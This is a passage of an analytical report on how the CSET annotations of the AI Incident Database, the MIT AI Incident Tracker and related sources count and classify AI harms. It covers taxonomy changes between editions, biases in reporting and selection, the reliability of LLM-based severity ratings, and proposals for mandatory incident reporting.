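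Those 17 incidents can't all be counted as injuries, because the harm type field covers harm "caused or nearly caused" and so includes near misses. Adding the 12 financial cases to get 29 incidents of tangible harm would also treat near misses as actual harm, and it might count some incidents twice, since annotators could choose more than one type. The total could also miss damage to property, which is not among the five types listed. The figure for deaths is more reliable, because annotators marked "yes" only if at least one person had died as a result of the event.

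Nearly half of the incidents were of negligible severity, which CSETv0 defines as minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to put right. The higher ratings cover both actual and narrowly avoided harm, so an incident in which a few people were almost killed could be rated "severe".

The severity ratings do not exactly follow CSETv0's written definitions. Under those definitions, a small number of deaths makes an incident severe, and many deaths make it critical, the highest level. All eight fatal incidents should therefore have one of those two ratings. The page lists six severe incidents, and its five listed values add up to 99, which leaves room for at most one critical incident, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower or unclear rating. The annotators may have had a good reason, such as doubt about the AI's part in the death.

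In an earlier reading of the CSETv0 data, the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* put incidents related to physical health and safety at 24 per cent of the total, compared with 17 of 100 on the database's page. It did not publish the underlying counts. The denominator may have left out incidents with no recorded harm type, since 17 is 24 per cent of about 71. Alternatively, annotators may not have finished, or may have revised some entries later.

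### Why the two editions cannot be merged

The fields have similar names in both editions but measure different things, so the 100 incidents cannot reliably be added to the 214 for a bigger sample or compared with them for signs of change.

| | CSETv0 | CSETv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | The primary sector | Any number of sectors |
| Government | Public administration and defence together | Public administration, defence and law enforcement separate |
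| Psychological harm | A harm type | No category |
| Physical and financial harm | Caused or nearly caused | Events, near-misses and issues separate |
| Discrimination | Any uneven distribution of harm | Different treatment based on a protected characteristic |
| Deaths | Yes or no | Number of people |

Information and communication accounts for 26 per cent of incidents in CSETv0 and, with 214 as the denominator, 38 per cent in CSETv1. This increase may not reflect a real rise in harm from online platforms. Annotators in the first edition recorded the main sector, while those in the second could add information and communication to an incident that mainly belonged elsewhere. Some or all of the increase could come from that rule. With 300 as the denominator, the CSETv1 share is about 27 per cent, almost the same as in CSETv0.

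The share of incidents involving race fell, by contrast, from 23 per cent to 20 per cent on the same denominator of 214. The field changed from covering uneven harm in general to covering differential treatment, so this fall does not show that racial bias became less common either.

The same event can also get a different result in each edition, as the Delhi metro crash did. Any incident that CSET annotated under both editions would appear twice in a merged total, possibly with conflicting answers.

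The editions differ in when CSET annotated the incidents, so an incident from 2016 could be in either one. Even if their definitions were identical, comparing the editions would not compare two periods. Looking for a trend would require sorting the incidents within a single edition by the year they occurred, which CSETv1 annotators recorded but the charts do not show.

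## How reporting and selection shape the shares and trends

A harm appears in CSET's figures only if someone notices it, a journalist or public body reports it, an editor adds it to the database, and CSET selects it for annotation. Each step excludes some kinds of harm more often than others, so the shares in the charts describe only the incidents that passed all four steps.

### Harms that nobody notices

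The press can report an AI harm only after someone realises that something went wrong and that AI was involved. This is easy when a robotaxi hits a cyclist, but much harder when a hidden score rules out a job applicant, because the applicant sees only a rejection.

Companies' own monitoring helps only partly. In an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also note that AI, unlike more mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for recording near-misses. CSET's records of near-misses and harm issues are therefore probably even less complete than its records of harm events, since a near-miss leaves no injury or lawsuit for a reporter to find.

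Some harms never occur as discrete events, so incident counts miss them. Hoffmann's examples are the consequences of AI's energy consumption, students' overreliance on AI and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. The MIT AI Incident Tracker leaves out labour displacement for the same reason. Several of these harms would count as tangible if they could be tied to an incident. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, a page from an older version of the tracker, lists only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level. This low count reflects what qualifies as an incident and does not show that AI has hardly affected the environment.

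### What journalists and companies report

More than 99 per cent of the reports in the database were in English in March 2023. Hoffmann and Frase concluded that the database probably undercounts incidents worldwide and favours those in English-speaking countries. But the figure counts articles, and English-language newspapers also cover events abroad, so it does not show what share of incidents happened in those countries.

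Journalists also prefer some stories to others. Hoffmann expects the database to overrepresent incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate, such as the misuse of generative AI. She thinks it may underrepresent "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where an organisation uses it. One of her examples is a Starbucks scheduling algorithm that gave staff constantly changing shifts and unstable incomes.

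Selective news coverage could raise or lower the share of incidents that involve tangible harm. News outlets almost everywhere report deaths, which raises the share, but they usually don't report the loss of a few hundred dollars to a cloned voice, which lowers it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The companies that build and run AI systems know the most about those systems' failures but have a reason not to disclose them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a written record of harms is what a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for in court. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction. Roughly two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome.

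Hoffmann and Frase expected the database to underrepresent incidents before deployment, because developers rarely publish anything about that stage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative puts such incidents at only 2 per cent of the total. Limited disclosure by developers also helps to explain why reports tend to lack the technical detail that annotators need to decide whether a system was AI.

### What editors enter

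Even a well-reported incident enters the database only when an editor adds it. Staff and volunteers have curated more than 5,000 reports by hand, on a budget that McGregor (2026) calls tight in *Funding the AIID*. The database's contents therefore depend partly on what they have time to look for.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, and they include 14 of the 25 that he grouped under political and civic influence. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. His search made the database more complete, but it also explains part of the surge in political deepfakes that would appear in a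 comparison with the previous quarter.

Other collections show how much the number of recorded incidents depends on method. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, counted 547 incidents in the AI Incident Database in September 2023. The AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection that draws on the same kind of media reports but also accepts "controversies", had already passed 1,100 entries that July. The OECD (2025) runs a monitor that processes news data automatically and now lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards. This is roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database has, partly because hazards include harm that has not happened.

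### What CSET chose to annotate

Hoffmann states that CSET did not select its annotated incidents at random, and that they were not representative of the database even at the time. She does not explain how CSET chose them, so nobody can correct for the selection by giving underrepresented incidents more weight.

Selection could distort the share of tangible harm, for example by changing the mix of sectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of incidents involving road vehicles cause tangible harm, compared with 10 per cent of those in online media. The table below keeps these percentages constant.

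| Invented scenario | Vehicle incidents | Media incidents | With tangible harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 40 + 5 = 45 | 45% |
| Media incidents quadruple | 50 | 200 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 24% |
| Press ignores most crashes | 20 | 50 | 16 + 5 = 21 | 30% |

When media incidents quadruple, the share of tangible harm falls by almost half, even though more people suffer tangible harm than before. In the last row, the share drops by a third only because journalists report fewer crashes, while the incidents that actually occur stay the same. An annotator who picked fewer vehicle cases would produce the same result.

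The actual mix of incidents has changed a great deal. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, incidents involving systems that generate images, video or voices have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of those reported. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, so its sample misses much of this growth. Including the newer cases could raise or lower the share of tangible harm. Deepfake pornography would usually lower it, while successful fraud would raise it, because stolen money is a tangible loss. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025.

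### The growth of the database and the shrinking sample

CSET's annotations have covered a shrinking share of the database since the project ended. The table uses 214 as the final number of annotated incidents.

| Date | Incidents in the database | Source | Annotated under CSETv1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | More than 540 | Hoffmann and Frase | About 100 | 19% |
| September 2024 | More than 750 | Paeth and colleagues | 214 | 29% |
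| October 2025 | More than 1,200 | Hoffmann | 214 | 18% |
| March 2026 | 1,366 | *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* | 214 | 16% |
| July 2026 | Up to 1,618 | Atherton | 214 | 13% |

The July figure is the highest incident number, so the true count could be slightly lower if editors skipped any numbers. If CSET's larger total of nearly 300 is right, coverage in July was about 19 per cent instead of 13.

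Even with such low coverage, a random sample of 214 incidents would be enough to estimate a share to within about seven percentage points. But CSET's sample was not random. It is also old, as more than half of the current entries were added after September 2024, by which time CSET had stopped annotating.

### Why more incidents need not mean more harm per use

The database more than doubled in size between September 2024 and July 2026. A count like this is the product of three quantities: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded in the database. Doubling any one of them would double the count, as could smaller increases in all three.

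To tell whether incidents rose because AI became more dangerous or because people used it more, one needs a measure of exposure, such as kilometres driven by robotaxis or the number of loan applications that an algorithm decided. Ten crashes in a million kilometres, for example, is a rate that one can compare with the rate for human drivers. The AI Incident Database does not record how much anyone used the systems in it, so its counts cannot show whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous to use.

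US crash data show how much reporting alone can change a count. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Dixon and Frase compare the 42 crashes that the regulator investigated between 2016 and 2021 (about eight a year) with the 522 it recorded between July 2021 and May 2023 (more than 270 a year). The first figure covers investigations and the second covers reports, and more of these cars were on the road by the end. But most of the increase must come from the new duty to report, because nothing suggests that the cars became thirty times more dangerous.

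The pace of editing can have a similar effect in the AI Incident Database. The database held more than 540 incidents in June 2023 and 547 in September, so editors seem to have added hardly any that summer, during the boom in generative AI. A slowdown in editing or an out-of-date count is a likelier explanation than a pause in harm.

Editors sometimes add incidents years after they occur. Their additions between May and July 2026 included a wrongful arrest from June 2021 and an investment scam that the database dates to 2020. Counting by date of entry would assign these harms to 2026. Counting by date of occurrence avoids that mistake, but the counts for the latest years will always be too low because editors have not yet found all the incidents from those years.

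The OECD's monitor offers a partial check on how media attention affects incident counts. In its data, incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Some of the rise in reported incidents may therefore come from journalists writing more about AI in general. The falling share does not show that AI has become safer, because news volume is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

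### A random sample, but of causes

Hoffmann's classification of 200 randomly drawn incidents removes one of these biases, CSET's choice of what to annotate. She linked 89 of the incidents (45 per cent) to AI failures. Another 48 (24 per cent) involved either misuse of an ordinary AI system or "harm by design" (a system built to do harm). She could not tell which, because outsiders rarely know what model was behind an incident. One incident can have several causes, so the categories overlap.

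With a sample of this size, the true proportion of AI failures in the database could easily be six or seven percentage points higher or lower. The larger limitation is that the cause of an incident does not determine the type of harm. Hoffmann's examples of harm by design include apps that make fake nude images, which do intangible harm, and shopping platforms that allegedly rigged their search results and cost competitors money, which is tangible harm. The number of injuries or financial losses therefore cannot be calculated from her 89 failures.

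Hoffmann found that most incidents involved unintentional harm, whereas the MIT tracker classes about half as intentional. Part of the difference may be that she treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. The tracker also includes newer incidents, and its proportion of intentional harm rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Extending CSET's categories to the whole database

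Unlike Hoffmann, the MIT tracker classifies every incident, about 1,600 according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Ten of its 13 categories are based on CSET's taxonomy, and three were added later. Five of the ten are tangible: physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five are toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and privacy infringement.

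A language model rates each incident in every category on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. In the version that Mylius described in April 2025, the model first summarised the reports and listed the harms in them. It then rated severity in a separate request, using only that list, because commentary in the original articles had led to misclassifications.

The closest thing to a yearly series on tangible harm for the whole database is an interactive chart of physical, financial and property harm, which readers can filter by category and severity. The written findings beside it give no totals for these three harms. They focus on causes and types of system, such as the rising proportion of fraud and the falling proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness. An older page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, reports that incidents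 with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This is also a count of reported incidents, so it has all the problems described above.

Anyone taking numbers from the chart has to choose a severity threshold. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so without a threshold every rated incident would count as physical harm. Adding the physical, financial and property counts would also be wrong, since a single crash can appear in all three.

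The reliability of the individual ratings is less clear. In the 2025 spot-checks, about 20 per cent of incidents had a rating that was one or two points off on a five-level scale, where two points is a large error. The team now reports that the model's ratings match a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts' ratings match each other, and says an article on this is forthcoming.

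*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports a pilot in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, conventionally labelled "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Scores of this kind can come out low when most ratings fall into one category, which may have happened here because most incidents do no harm of most types. Still, if two experts agree only this well, matching them does not make a rating reliable.

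The comparison also favours the model somewhat. The pilot compared the two reviewers' initial labels with each other, but compared the models' labels with those the reviewers agreed on after discussion. The agreed labels should contain fewer mistakes, which makes them easier to match. The pilot also covered only ten incidents. The team plans a larger study and intends to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, so figures from different versions of the tracker may not be comparable.

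A perfect classifier would label every incident in the database correctly, but that would solve only the last of the four selection problems. The database would still lack harms that journalists never reported or editors never entered.

### Whether mandatory reporting would help

Dixon and Frase propose a system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and could report others voluntarily. Members of the public could also submit reports. An independent board would investigate the most significant cases.

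Their best evidence comes from health care. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in its hospitals between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of making reporting mandatory, because the voluntary system asked for "sentinel events", which involve death or severe or permanent harm, while New York's list was probably broader. But different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a ratio of more than sixty to one.

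A duty to report would probably greatly improve the data on serious tangible harm. A company would have to report a crash whether or not a newspaper covered it, and regardless of language. Regulators could also demand the technical facts that annotators now lack. In a follow-up, CSET includes technical data, the severity of harm and the circumstances of the incident in its list of what every mandatory report should contain.

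But such a duty would create its own selection effect, because the law has to define which incidents count. Sidhu and colleagues compare the existing thresholds. The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Its definition leaves out near-misses and does not list financial loss separately. California's SB 53 is narrower and requires developers of the most advanced models to report events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Neither law seems likely to cover the database's Incident 1482, in which a man in Washington lost $13,000 to a scammer imitating his daughter's voice. Under CSET's taxonomy, that would be an ordinary case of financial harm.

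Even with a duty to report, companies would still fear liability, as McGregor describes, and they could not report harms they fail to notice. He doubts that governments can easily win a political fight over data that exposes powerful firms to lawsuits, and recommends that they start with AI security incidents, where reporting is already established. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and set out a path to federal reporting.

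Dixon and Frase accept that mandatory reporting alone would miss incidents outside its scope, so they want to keep the voluntary and public channels. That would make the collection more complete, but each channel would need its own count. If an agency merged the counts, the total would jump whenever a new reporting requirement took effect, as the crash figures did in 2021. To calculate a rate, the agency would also have to require companies to report how much people use their systems, including those with no incidents.
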